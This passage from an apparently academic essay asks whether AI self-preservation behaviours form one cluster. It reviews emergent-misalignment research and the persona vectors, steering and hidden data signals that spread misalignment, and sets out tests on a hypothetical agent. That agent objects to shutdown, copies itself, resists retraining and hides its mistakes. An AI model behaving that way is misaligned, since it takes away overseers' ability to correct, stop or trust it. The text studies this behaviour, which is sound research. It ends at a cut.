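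Most earlier studies reported a single number, the proportion of bad answers to a few standard questions. Domingues and colleagues found that the rate on the usual eight questions tracked the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But this rate left 40.5 per cent of the variance in the models' profiles unexplained, and a version with 56 questions left 35.8 per cent. In 68 per cent of 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Models trained on wrong mathematics had an average rate of zero on the standard questions, but their average shift in deception was 0.31.

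In an appendix, Domingues and colleagues estimated how many independent ways the eight behaviours vary. They first subtracted each dataset's average profile to leave only the variation between models, then calculated an effective number of dimensions. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of variance that the components explain, this number is 1/(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …). It is 8 if all eight components are equally large, and 1 if one component explains everything. The result was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when they shuffled the data at random. The first component explained 77.5 per cent of the variance and affected all eight behaviours in the same direction. The next explained 9.8 per cent and was mostly deception, and another explained 4.1 per cent and was mostly help with weapons.

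This is consistent with the 40.5 per cent. The 1.63 dimensions describe the behaviours after the differences between datasets are removed, whereas the single rate must also account for those differences. Its questions are also not the best possible summary of the eight behaviours.

The strong first component suggests a common cause, but that cause could simply be that fine-tuning affects some models more than others. All eight behaviours would then shift more in those models, whether or not anything else connects them. Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.565 on average, while Qwen3.8-27B shifted by only 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture. The 104 cases also came from only eight original models. Each combination was trained only once, so the study can't show how much the profiles would vary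 between runs.

Deception, too, may be less separate than it appears. The two judge models agreed only moderately with a human annotator, averaging 0.59 and 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.44 and 0.36 for deception, and both scored 0.30 for help with weapons. Each figure rests on about 22 responses and one annotator. Still, the judges were least reliable on the two behaviours that departed most from the common pattern, so some of the departure could be measurement error. The choice of threshold mattered much less. When Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of thresholds, only closely ranked models changed places.

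Self-preservation is not among the eight behaviours. The nearest is anti-human sentiment, which includes items about escaping human oversight and gaining power. Averaging several behaviours into one measure of self-preservation could hide differences between them, as it would have for sycophancy. Fine-tuning made models more likely to echo a user's politics (a shift of 0.248) but had almost no effect on whether they abandoned an answer when asked "are you sure?" (a shift of 0.005).

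Both studies found that many kinds of bad conduct go together. To show that self-preservation is a cluster of its own, researchers would have to find correlations beyond what this general pattern predicts. If objecting had a loading of 0.8 on the general component and copying a loading of 0.7, the component alone would produce a correlation of about 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between them. An observed correlation of 0.56 would therefore not be evidence of a separate self-preservation cluster, but a correlation of 0.75 would mean that something else also connects the two behaviours.

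### Three arrangements of causes that give the same correlations

Suppose researchers measured the four behaviours separately in a very large number of models and found that every pair correlated at 0.49. At least three arrangements of causes would produce that result.

One internal state might affect all four behaviours, with a loading of 0.7 for each. Two behaviours connected only through that state correlate at the product of their loadings, which is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

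Instead of sharing a common cause, the four behaviours might each be linked directly to the other three, making six links in total. Hiding misconduct, for example, could protect a habit of self-copying from correction. We can express the strength of a link as a partial correlation, *p*, which is the correlation that remains between two behaviours when the other two are held constant. If all six links are equally strong, the ordinary correlation between any two behaviours is *r* = *p*/(1 − 2*p*). If *p* is 0.2475, then *r* is 0.2475/0.505 = 0.49. The ordinary correlation is about twice the partial one because each pair of behaviours is also linked indirectly through the other two.

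Or four independent mechanisms might each affect a different three of the four behaviours. Any two behaviours would then share two mechanisms. If each mechanism accounts for 24.5 per cent of the variance in each behaviour it affects, the correlation between any two behaviours is 0.245 + 0.245 = 0.49. This is a several-mechanism cluster, and losing one mechanism would weaken the connections between its behaviours but not eliminate them.

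Testing more AI models would not help to choose between these arrangements, because all three predict the same correlation for every pair of behaviours. Holding two behaviours constant would not help either. The other two would still have a partial correlation of about 0.25 in all three arrangements, even if a single state caused everything, because two behaviours measure that state imperfectly. A factor analysis would also give one factor with loadings of 0.7 in all three, so the good fit of a one-factor model is not evidence that one thing inside the AI models produces the behaviours.

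Correlations can still rule some accounts out. If all the correlations were near zero, there would be no cluster to explain. If a single common cause alone explained the correlations among the four behaviours, the correlation between objecting and copying times that between resisting and hiding would equal the correlation between objecting and resisting times that between copying and hiding. If the first two correlations were 0.7 each and the other two were 0.2 each, the products would be 0.49 and 0.04, so one cause could not produce the pattern alone.

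When the correlations are all equal, researchers can tell the three arrangements apart only by changing a behaviour or a suspected cause and recording what happens to the rest. Gupta and colleagues similarly distinguish between evidence of what a model does, which scores and correlations can provide, and evidence of why, which requires interventions and tests of rival explanations.

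## Finding what could hold the behaviours together

Mallards keep interbreeding, and this continues to affect the traits of each new generation. A language model's training usually ends before customers use it, and its weights then stay fixed. Training may explain why an agent both objects to shutdown and hides its mistakes, but once training has ended, it does nothing to keep the two behaviours together. Anyone who thinks a drive has stabilizing mechanisms therefore has to say when those mechanisms operate.

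### Producing a cluster and maintaining it

A process produces a cluster if it causes the behaviours to start occurring together. It maintains the cluster if the behaviours would stop occurring together without it, or if it brings them back together after something has separated them. Fixed weights don't maintain a cluster, because they preserve any combination of tendencies equally well, including a tendency to object without copying.

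Suppose developers retrain the server agent until it no longer objects to shutdown, and the other three behaviours remain. If the objections return during later training on unrelated tasks, something in the model or its training maintains the cluster. If they never return, the original training may have produced the cluster without anything maintaining it afterwards.

Researchers could look for maintenance over four different spans:

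- **Within a conversation.** Whatever a model writes becomes part of the text it processes next. An agent that has called its replacement a threat may therefore go on to act accordingly. A researcher can delete that sentence and see whether the later behaviour changes.
- **Across prompts.** Many different prompts might activate the same internal state, which would keep the behaviours together as the agent's instructions and tools change.
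- **Through further training.** A mechanism could restore a behaviour that developers had trained away, or make the other behaviours change along with it.
- **Across model generations.** A new model may start from new weights but learn from much the same documents and tasks as the last one. This is the closest parallel to a species.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence about what connects a model's behaviours comes from research on emergent misalignment. This research concerns bad conduct in general, so it can show what sort of mechanism might connect the four self-preserving behaviours, but not that such a mechanism connects them.

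In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. The answer to each task was code with a security flaw that was not pointed out. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80 per cent of new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time to eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. After fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent for the more recent GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker models.

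These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the same group found a rate of only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of comparison model. The first learned from secure code. The second learned from the same insecure code, but in examples where users had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The third learned to comply with harmful requests. None became similarly misaligned. The models trained on unrequested insecure code still usually refused openly harmful requests, so they had not simply lost the habit of refusing.

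In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned models on the sequences, which often included numbers such as 666. These models also became misaligned, especially when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Sequences that GPT-4o had produced without the instruction had almost no such effect.

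Some models can become misaligned without any safety training. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained-only version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code, it too gave many misaligned answers. The exact rate is uncertain because they had to embed the questions in a programming task, which made it hard to separate misaligned answers from insecure code.

### A shared direction in the activations

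One possible explanation is that a single internal pattern affects many harmful behaviours, and fine-tuning on any of them strengthens it. At each point in its computation, a model's activations form a long list of numbers (5,120 in the model that Nadaf studied). A "direction" is a fixed pattern of changes to that list.

In *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for directions that correspond to character traits. A persona vector is the average activations when the model shows a trait, minus the average when it doesn't:

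*v* = mean(*a* with the trait) − mean(*a* without it)

Researchers can then steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations, *a*′ = *a* + α*v*. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait. For example, if each list had only two numbers, subtracting an average of (1, 0) from an average of (3, 1) would give the vector (2, 1). With α = 0.5, activations of (1, 2) would then become (2, 2.5).

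*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found that the further fine-tuning had moved a model along a persona vector, the more strongly it tended to show the corresponding trait. Even training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made models more inclined to evil. Chen and colleagues proposed measuring training data against the vectors to identify risky datasets before they are used. Betley and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that adding or subtracting such vectors can change the level of emergent misalignment.

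Finding a vector for each trait doesn't show that the traits share a cause, since the vectors could be unrelated. Nadaf looked for shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran each answer through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code and sports, and summarised each domain's differences as a subspace, or small set of directions. The average overlap between domains was 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces.

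Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing the shared subspace from its activations. The rate of misaligned answers was 0.0 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent without the removal and 27.5 per cent when Nadaf removed a random subspace instead. Adding the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

Those results seem to favour a common cause, but removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful task. It may have left the model unable to represent any bad adviser, which would be a much broader change than removing one link between behaviours. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36 per cent. The subspace was therefore more important for producing the misalignment than for sustaining it, unless removal at that stage was a weaker intervention.

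In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) also found only a partial effect when they removed a misalignment direction from a Qwen2.5 model. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 21 to 10 per cent. They concluded that models trained on different harmful datasets have partly shared directions rather than a single universal one.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, some of which people can interpret. Across four models, they chose 126 features that fine-tuning on harmful advice had strengthened and that seemed related to bad conduct. Boosting 25 of these made a harmlessly fine-tuned model misaligned. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, associated with requests for an "evil" or uncensored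 assistant, produced a misalignment rate of 62 per cent, compared with at most 35 per cent from harmful fine-tuning.

But the features had different effects. In Gemma 2 9B, one led to dreams of world domination, another to strict rules about gender and another to calls for collective action. The feature that best induced misalignment in that model did not reliably suppress it after harmful fine-tuning. This pattern looks more like several overlapping causes than one, although a sparse autoencoder may split a single cause into several features.

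An experiment on honesty also suggests that no single direction is responsible. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama-3.3-70B model that, after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 40.7 per cent of the time and whose honesty score fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Two methods of steering it toward honesty raised the score to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent, well above the original level, but left misalignment rates of 24.2 and 20.8 per cent. Honesty is connected to the rest of the model's conduct, since steering toward it reduced misalignment, but much of the misalignment did not depend on dishonesty.

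### Other explanations of emergent misalignment

Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on why narrow training has such broad effects. On one view, the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training selects an "Assistant" from among them. Giving a user flawed code without a warning fits a malicious character better than a helpful assistant, so fine-tuning on such code shifts the model toward the malicious one.

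Betley and colleagues suggest that the broad effect of training depends on the intent implied by the training data. This would explain why training on insecure code had little broad effect when the user had asked for insecure code. Their suggestion is compatible with the persona explanation, because the implied intent could determine which character the model shifts toward.

Nadaf tested the role of intent by comparing the first training step on insecure code with that on the same code presented as educational. Without the educational framing, the code pushed the model harder toward misaligned answers for 69 per cent of the groups of test prompts, but the average difference was only about 7 per cent of the effect the two versions shared. Ordinary chat data pushed the model toward misaligned answers even more than insecure code did. After 375 steps, models trained on the educational version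 gave at least as many misaligned answers as the others. In this model, at least, intent detectably influenced training but did not determine the outcome.

Other explanations concern the training process. *Knowingly Wrong* reports an argument by Soligo and colleagues that it is easier to train a model to be bad in general than to be bad at only one thing. Drake and Eberstadt found that the method of fine-tuning matters too. Low-rank adaptation restricts changes in the weights to a few patterns, and the rank is the number of patterns. When they used this method to train Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 10.4 per cent at rank 1 to 1.3 per cent at rank 64. The rate was only about 0.3 per cent when all the weights could change freely.

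Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a restricted method reuses an existing persona as a shortcut, whereas an unrestricted one can build a separate solution for the narrow task. This can't be the whole explanation, because in their own experiments, training all the weights on bad medical advice still caused misalignment in about 22 per cent of answers. Costa and Vicente (2026) also report in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that GPT-4.1 became strongly misaligned after full fine-tuning on insecure code.

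*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that fine-tuning erodes the alignment a model already has. Drake and Eberstadt compared this with the persona explanation by measuring which way the activations moved. They used the cosine, which is 1 for movement in the same direction as a reference, 0 at right angles to it and −1 in the opposite direction. All four versions of the aligned model moved back toward its pretrained state, with cosines between about −0.75 and −0.80, whether they were fine-tuned on secure or insecure code. But only the version that became misaligned moved toward the misalignment persona, so erosion alone was not enough to cause misalignment in these models. Erosion also can't easily explain misalignment in the purely pretrained model that Betley and colleagues tested, which had no alignment training to lose.

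Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They asked models to answer 30 moral questions as each of 100 characters, ten times per question. GPT-4o gave ratings at the ends of the scale 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 73 per cent after training on insecure code and 48 per cent after training on secure code. Across four model families, a measure of how consistently each character answered fell by an average of 75 per cent after training on insecure code and 60 per cent after training on secure code, so much of the instability came from fine-tuning itself. If Costa and Vicente are right, some harmful behaviours may appear together because the model's usual assistant character has become less stable, even if no single villainous character has replaced it.

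### Characters in human-written text

If personas connect a model's behaviours, the connections may come from pretraining. A model gets better at predicting a story if it learns that a character who deceives people is also likely to seek power. This could produce a cluster without anyone rewarding the model for deception or power-seeking.

To find out what text might have produced the features they had identified, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. Many of these were about villains, domination or manipulation, and common sources included political blogs and fan pages about fictional characters. The models' training data are not public, so the search used a similar collection. It also can't show that the features came from these documents, because a feature can activate on text that played no part in creating it.

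When the researchers fine-tuned models on the human-written documents, they did not get clear emergent misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. They then had another model use each document as the starting point for a new question and answer. Gemma 3 trained on these pairs gave misaligned answers 10.4 per cent of the time, with fewer than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random documents led to a misalignment rate of 4.0 per cent. The villainous content therefore contributed to the misalignment, but only in a form that the model could easily connect with its role as an assistant.

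This suggests that stories in the pretraining data might teach a model which traits go together, and that fine-tuning might then make the assistant adopt those traits. A better test would remove such stories before pretraining and then repeat the fine-tuning, but Vetter and colleagues could not afford it.

Once pretraining is over, the stories can't maintain anything in that model. They could maintain a cluster only across generations of models, if developers keep training new ones on similar text.

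### Rewards, subgoals and shared practices

Reinforcement learning on long tasks could link objecting and hiding errors by rewarding both, since either can keep a manager from stopping the job. It could maintain that link for as long as developers kept using such rewards.

Reinforcement learning can lead to broad misalignment. Vetter and colleagues cite cases involving badly specified rewards, and even rewards that seemed harmless. But these cases don't show that the behaviours occur together because training rewarded them together. To test that, developers could reward one copy of a model for objecting, another for hiding errors and a third for both. If the copy rewarded only for objecting also began to hide errors, something other than joint reward would have to connect the two.

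The behaviours might also support one another as subgoals. An agent that keeps running has more time to gain money and computing power, which it could use to run copies of itself that keep working after a shutdown. Boyd's condition 2 allows for this kind of mutual support. It could occur within a single long task, if an agent that had lost one way to keep running used its resources to find another. It could also occur during further training, if resistance to retraining protected the agent's other habits.

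The case for this mechanism rests mainly on Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments about what an agent with a goal has reason to do. Emergent misalignment adds little support, because Betley and colleagues describe it as diffuse harmful behaviour that isn't directed at a goal. In a more relevant experiment, researchers would tell an agent, credibly, that another system will finish the agent's job if the agent is shut down. If the four behaviours support one another only as means to finishing that job, all of them should become less common.

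Researchers have found the same cluster of behaviours, called emergent misalignment, in models from the GPT, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. This could be because the companies train their models in similar ways, because the researchers often used the same harmful datasets and test questions, or because of something more general about neural networks.

Developers also sometimes train models on text that other models wrote. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that this can pass on misalignment even when the text looks harmless. The researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded sequences containing numbers with known negative associations, such as 666 or 911. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. A cluster could therefore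 persist across generations of models even if no document describes it, although the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary development.

### Do models recover a trait?

The best evidence of maintenance would be a behaviour that came back after developers removed it, without new training that favoured it. The closest results so far do not show this.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied recovery within a single answer. They asked models to explain ordinary subjects while boosting a feature for an unrelated topic. One model, asked about probability while steered toward body positions, first wrote about standing and sitting. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability, even though the steering continued. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent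 of 4,877 steered responses, while four smaller models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. No model restarted an answer in 7,892 trials without steering.

Part of the explanation is that the model processes its own earlier text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without steering, it corrected itself even more often, in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases. While steering continued, text written after a correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 when the researchers instead supplied a relevant opening of the same length, and 8.7 when they supplied none. Having relevant text to continue from therefore explains about half the improvement, and the cause of the rest is unclear.

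These experiments show that something can bring an answer back to its topic during a conversation, but not that anything restores a character trait or a drive. If a similar process affected the server agent, its earlier objections to shutdown might help restore its resistance after steering had weakened it. Researchers could test this by steering one agent from the start of a conversation and another only after it had objected.

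Nadaf tried to remove misalignment from fine-tuned models by editing their weights, and three different edits failed. After one edit, adding the persona subspace to the activations brought misaligned answers back as strongly as before, and about 97 per cent of the subspace that Nadaf then extracted from the edited model lay within the part that the edit was supposed to have cleared. This is evidence that the misalignment survived the edits, not that the model restored it. The edits used weight directions that overlapped with the misalignment direction little more than they would by chance, so they had probably missed most of it, and the model had no further training in which to recover.

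Drake and Eberstadt report something closer to compensation. When they steered a model away from the misalignment persona during training on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers in later testing rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent. They repeated this result in three training runs. Steering in random directions did not raise the rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fitting the bad advice requires activations 2 units along the persona vector. If researchers subtract 2 units throughout training, the weights have to supply 4 to reach the same place. When the subtraction stops, the model is at 4 instead of 2. Chen and colleagues did the opposite to prevent a trait. They added the vector during training, so the weights had to supply less of it, and the trait was weaker once they stopped adding it. In both cases the training data pushed the model toward the trait, so neither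 result shows that the model's other behaviours would restore a missing one.

Other results suggest that misalignment is easy to reverse. Betley and colleagues report that later training on a fairly small number of harmless examples can greatly reduce it, even if the examples come from another narrow field. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also notes several quick ways to realign a model. A cluster that is strongly maintained through training should be harder to remove. However, *Knowingly Wrong* notes that some harmless fine-tuning only hides misalignment from standard tests, so a low misalignment score after retraining doesn't prove that the cluster has gone.

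### Which account each mechanism would support

| Candidate mechanism | When it could maintain the cluster | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Shared direction or persona | Across prompts | The common-cause account, if all the behaviours depend on it |
| Characters in human-written text | Across generations | The several-mechanism account, if other processes also link the behaviours |
| Joint rewards | During further reinforcement learning | The several-mechanism account, if the link partly survives when the rewards change |
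| Subgoals that support one another | Within a conversation and through further training | The several-mechanism account, if the behaviours strengthen one another in more than one way |
| Similar training practices | Across generations | The several-mechanism account if the practices link behaviours, or the behavioural-list account if developers train each one separately |

Removing a shared direction only partly reduces emergent misalignment. This is evidence against a simple common cause, but it doesn't rule one out, because the intervention might suppress only part of a single cause. If researchers removed the direction completely and many of the behaviours still occurred together, the case for several mechanisms would be much stronger.

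Several training processes might also act through one internal state. Nadaf compared three published models, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for randomly altered models. If a drive arose this way, developers would have to change several training processes to prevent it, whereas an operator with a finished model might need to target only one state.

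## Testing whether the cluster survives disturbance and predicts new cases

A common cause and a cluster maintained by several mechanisms can produce the same correlations, so researchers have to change something and see which behaviours change with it. Suppose the server agent objects to shutdown in 40 per cent of test runs, and copies itself, resists retraining and hides its mistakes at the same rate in separate tests. These and all later rates for this agent are invented.

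### Four ways to disturb the agent

A researcher makes each of the following changes to a fresh copy of the model, then repeats the tests for all four behaviours:

1. She changes the context, for example by deleting a sentence in the prompt that stresses the importance of the job.
2. She trains away one behaviour, by fine-tuning the model until it rarely objects to shutdown.
3. She suppresses one candidate mechanism, for example by removing a persona direction from the activations.
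4. She suppresses a second candidate mechanism, first alone and then together with the other one.

Changing the context matters because a scenario can itself produce the behaviour researchers are looking for. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a study of shutdown resistance in which a harmful act was the only option that preserved the model's goal. The models may have been solving the problem the scenario posed rather than protecting themselves. Adding a harmless option to the scenario would help distinguish the two explanations.

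Each behaviour also needs its own score. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes 36 scenarios for models fine-tuned to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. The scenarios cover shutdown, replacement, migration, lockout and deactivation, but a judge model gives each conversation a single score from 1 to 10. One model, playing a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, scored 8 for arguing strongly in its own favour, although it neither refused nor deceived anyone. An average of these scores could not show whether a disturbance that reduced the arguing also reduced the deception.

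*Network Psychometrics* (2016) points out that treating insomnia alone would not relieve feelings of worthlessness if a hidden common cause were the only link between them, but it could if the symptoms affected each other. A similar test on an AI would train away one behaviour and check whether the others change. The result would be hard to interpret because fine-tuning rarely acts on one behaviour alone. It changes weights that the other behaviours may also depend on.

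The researcher should therefore also prevent objections without any training, for example by deleting each one from the conversation before the agent continues. If the agent then hides fewer mistakes, its objections were probably helping to cause the hiding. If it copies itself more often, that would suggest that objecting and self-copying serve the same aim.

### What each account predicts

To get definite predictions, suppose that 4 of the 40 percentage points for each behaviour come from accidents and unrelated habits. On the common-cause account, one internal state supplies the other 36 points for every behaviour. On the behavioural-list account, a separate cause supplies the 36 points for each behaviour. For the cluster account, suppose that four mechanisms each add 12 points to a different set of three behaviours, so that every behaviour gets 3 × 12 = 36 points. This is a simplification,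 since real effects may not add up this way.

The table gives the predicted rates for objecting, copying, resisting and hiding, in that order.

| Disturbance | Common cause | Behavioural list | Several-mechanism cluster | Where predictions overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | Everywhere |
| Change the context so that one cause has half its usual effect | 22, 22, 22, 22 | 22, 40, 40, 40 | 34, 34, 34, 40 | All four rates also fall on the list account if the change affects every behaviour's separate cause |
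| Train away objecting | 4, 40, 40, 40, or 4, 4, 4, 4 if training removes the shared state | 4, 40, 40, 40 | 4, 40, 40, 40, or lower rates for the others if the behaviours support one another | All three accounts allow the other rates to stay at 40 |
| Suppress one mechanism | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 40, 40, 40 | 28, 28, 28, 40 | Partly suppressing a common cause can look like suppressing one of several mechanisms |
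| Suppress two mechanisms | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 40, 40 | 16, 16, 28, 28 | A cluster with only two mechanisms would also fall to 4, 4, 4, 4 |

Removing persona directions has so far reduced emergent misalignment without ending it, and a partial reduction is hard to interpret. If all four rates fall to 28, the researcher may have removed a third of a single cause, or the whole of one mechanism that affects every behaviour. She can tell which by increasing the suppression. The rates should keep falling towards 4 if there is a single cause, but level off at 28 if there are several mechanisms.

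Strong suppression can also damage the model, and an agent may stop objecting only because it now writes nonsense. The researcher therefore needs to check that the agent can still do its ordinary tasks, and that an equally large change in a random direction doesn't have the same effect.

The table assumes that each mechanism contributes separately, but one mechanism may be able to compensate for the loss of another. Suppressing a persona direction might then leave all four rates at 40, and so might removing the effects of reinforcement learning, while doing both brought the rates down to 4. Testing the mechanisms only one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered, so each is tested alone and then both are tested together.

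A fall in the rates of two behaviours is also different from a loss of the connection between them. Suppose an agent objects in 40 per cent of runs and hides a mistake in 40 per cent. It hides a mistake in 64 per cent of the runs in which it objects and in 24 per cent of the others, a gap of 40 points. If a disturbance halves both overall rates to 20 per cent, the agent could hide a mistake in 52 per cent of the runs in which it objects and 12 per cent of the others, which is still a gap of 40 points. Both overall rates could also stay at 40 per cent while the gap disappeared. The definition of a several-mechanism cluster concerns the gap, so a researcher who recorded only the rates would wrongly conclude that the cluster had broken down in the first case and survived in the second.

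### An experiment on 24 traits

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used a similar procedure but raised traits instead of removing them. They studied 24 traits, including self-preservation, power-seeking and sycophancy, in three models. They tried to raise each trait through instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations and reinforcement learning, though not every method suited every model. After each attempt they measured all 24 traits. When they succeeded in raising a trait, the others typically shifted about a quarter as much.

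Much of this spillover had little to do with which trait the researchers were trying to raise. They also fine-tuned copies of each model on answers meant to express no particular trait. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, this shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. Fine-tuning that model to raise a trait also tended to move it towards its purely pretrained version, whichever trait they chose.

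The server agent needs the same control. Suppose training away its objections lowers copying from 40 to 30 per cent, but fine-tuning on neutral answers alone lowers it to 33 per cent. Then only 3 of the 10 points are evidence of a connection between objecting and copying.

Spillover from fine-tuning was also asymmetric. Hunter and colleagues used the effect of training on trait B on trait A to predict the reverse effect. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was only 0.18, compared with 0.56 for reinforcement learning. If one internal state linked two traits and training acted through that state, raising either trait should tend to raise the other. The asymmetry is therefore some evidence against a simple common cause, but it is weak because the demonstrations for one trait often expressed others and the researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only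 once.

The researchers found three groups among 19 of the traits, but self-preservation didn't belong consistently to any of them. Its largest average loading was −0.07, whereas power-seeking had a loading of 0.81 on one group. Yet fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations on the researchers' scale. Self-preservation can evidently respond to changes in another trait without varying along with a broad group of traits. Like Petrova and Burden's benchmark, however, the study measures self-preservation with only a single score.

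### Reynolds's indices of stability

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, applies Boyd's theory to general intelligence in AI. Reynolds argues that intelligence consists of a set of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them present under stress, so a test given once can't show that a system has it. The paper is a proposal with illustrative data, and Reynolds did not measure any AI system.

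It distinguishes clusters in a single agent from clusters in a population. Reasoning and memory may stay together in one person because each compensates when the other weakens. Across a population, they may go together because people have similar schooling. Reynolds evaluates individual AI systems and treats influences on the population as background.

An experiment on one finished model can't test a claim about how models come to have similar drives. Even if stories in the training data produced the same cluster of behaviours across models, developers might be able to remove any one behaviour from a finished model without affecting the rest.

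Reynolds proposes three indices, each running from 0 to 1. The profile index measures whether a system's relative strengths stay the same when conditions change. The second index measures how much of its learning the system retains in fresh sessions one, three and seven days later. The third measures how much the system reduces its errors over repeated attempts. The second and third concern learning and have no obvious equivalent for a drive, but the profile index is easy to adapt.

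A researcher would list the rates of the four behaviours before a disturbance, list them again afterwards, and correlate the two lists. She would repeat this for each disturbance and average the correlations, using a standard transformation that makes averaging them more accurate. If the mean correlation is *r̄*, the index is:

profile index = (1 + *r̄*)/2

The index can't use the agent's original rates, because a correlation is undefined when all the numbers in a list are equal. Suppose instead that the rates are 60, 50, 30 and 20 per cent:

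| Rates after the disturbance | Correlation with 60, 50, 30, 20 | Profile index | Average rate as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 25, 15, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6, 5, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 30, 60, 20, 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Cutting every rate by half, or even by nine-tenths, gives a perfect score. Reynolds therefore recommends reporting the change in the average level next to the index, as in the last column.

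The middle of the scale is also misleading. Reynolds describes an index near 0.5 as "halfway to random reorganization", but 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of zero, so the new profile has no linear relationship to the old one. Reynolds also calls a system highly brittle if its index is below 0.3, but an index that low requires a correlation below −0.4, which means the profile has partly reversed.

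Four behaviours are too few for a precise index in any case. Reynolds designed the index for ten abilities and gives the standard error of the transformed average as 1/√((*n* − 3)*d*), where *n* is the number of abilities and *d* the number of disturbances. With four behaviours and four disturbances, the standard error is 0.5. A mean correlation of 0.8 would give an index of 0.9, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.56 to 0.98. Even that interval assumes that the disturbances give independent results, but they all share the same baseline.

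More fundamentally, a stable profile doesn't show that the behaviours are connected. Four unrelated behaviours will score 1 if nothing changes their rates. The index could help describe how a drive responds to disturbance, but it can't distinguish between the three accounts.

Reynolds combines the three indices by multiplying them and taking the cube root. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.55, and a zero on any index brings the combined score almost to zero. This formula may suit general intelligence if all three forms of stability are essential to it, as Reynolds thinks. It would be a poor way to score a cluster maintained by several mechanisms, which has to survive the loss of any one of them.

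Reynolds also distinguishes external supports that add to an ability from those that substitute for a missing one. In an invented example, two systems each answer 80 per cent of retrieval questions correctly with full support. When the support is reduced and then removed, one system's score falls to 70 and then 65 per cent, and the other's to 45 and then 20. A researcher could weaken the server agent's instructions in steps in the same way. A steep fall in the four behaviours would show that they depend on the instructions, but the drive could still be real.

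For research on drives, the most useful part of the proposal may be that it states which results would falsify it. For example, Reynolds predicts that systems that retain little of what they learn will lose more of their reasoning ability after 72 hours than equally able systems that retain a lot. If both kinds of system hold up equally well, the account is wrong about how memory and reasoning are related. Reynolds would abandon or substantially revise the whole framework if, among other things, the stability scores predicted no outcome of interest once systems were in use. The exact thresholds are provisional.

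A defender of the several-mechanism account could make a similar commitment about self-preservation, for example by agreeing in advance to give up the account if suppressing any single mechanism reduces the gap between objecting and hiding from 40 points to fewer than 10.

### Behaviour that reappears with the right cue

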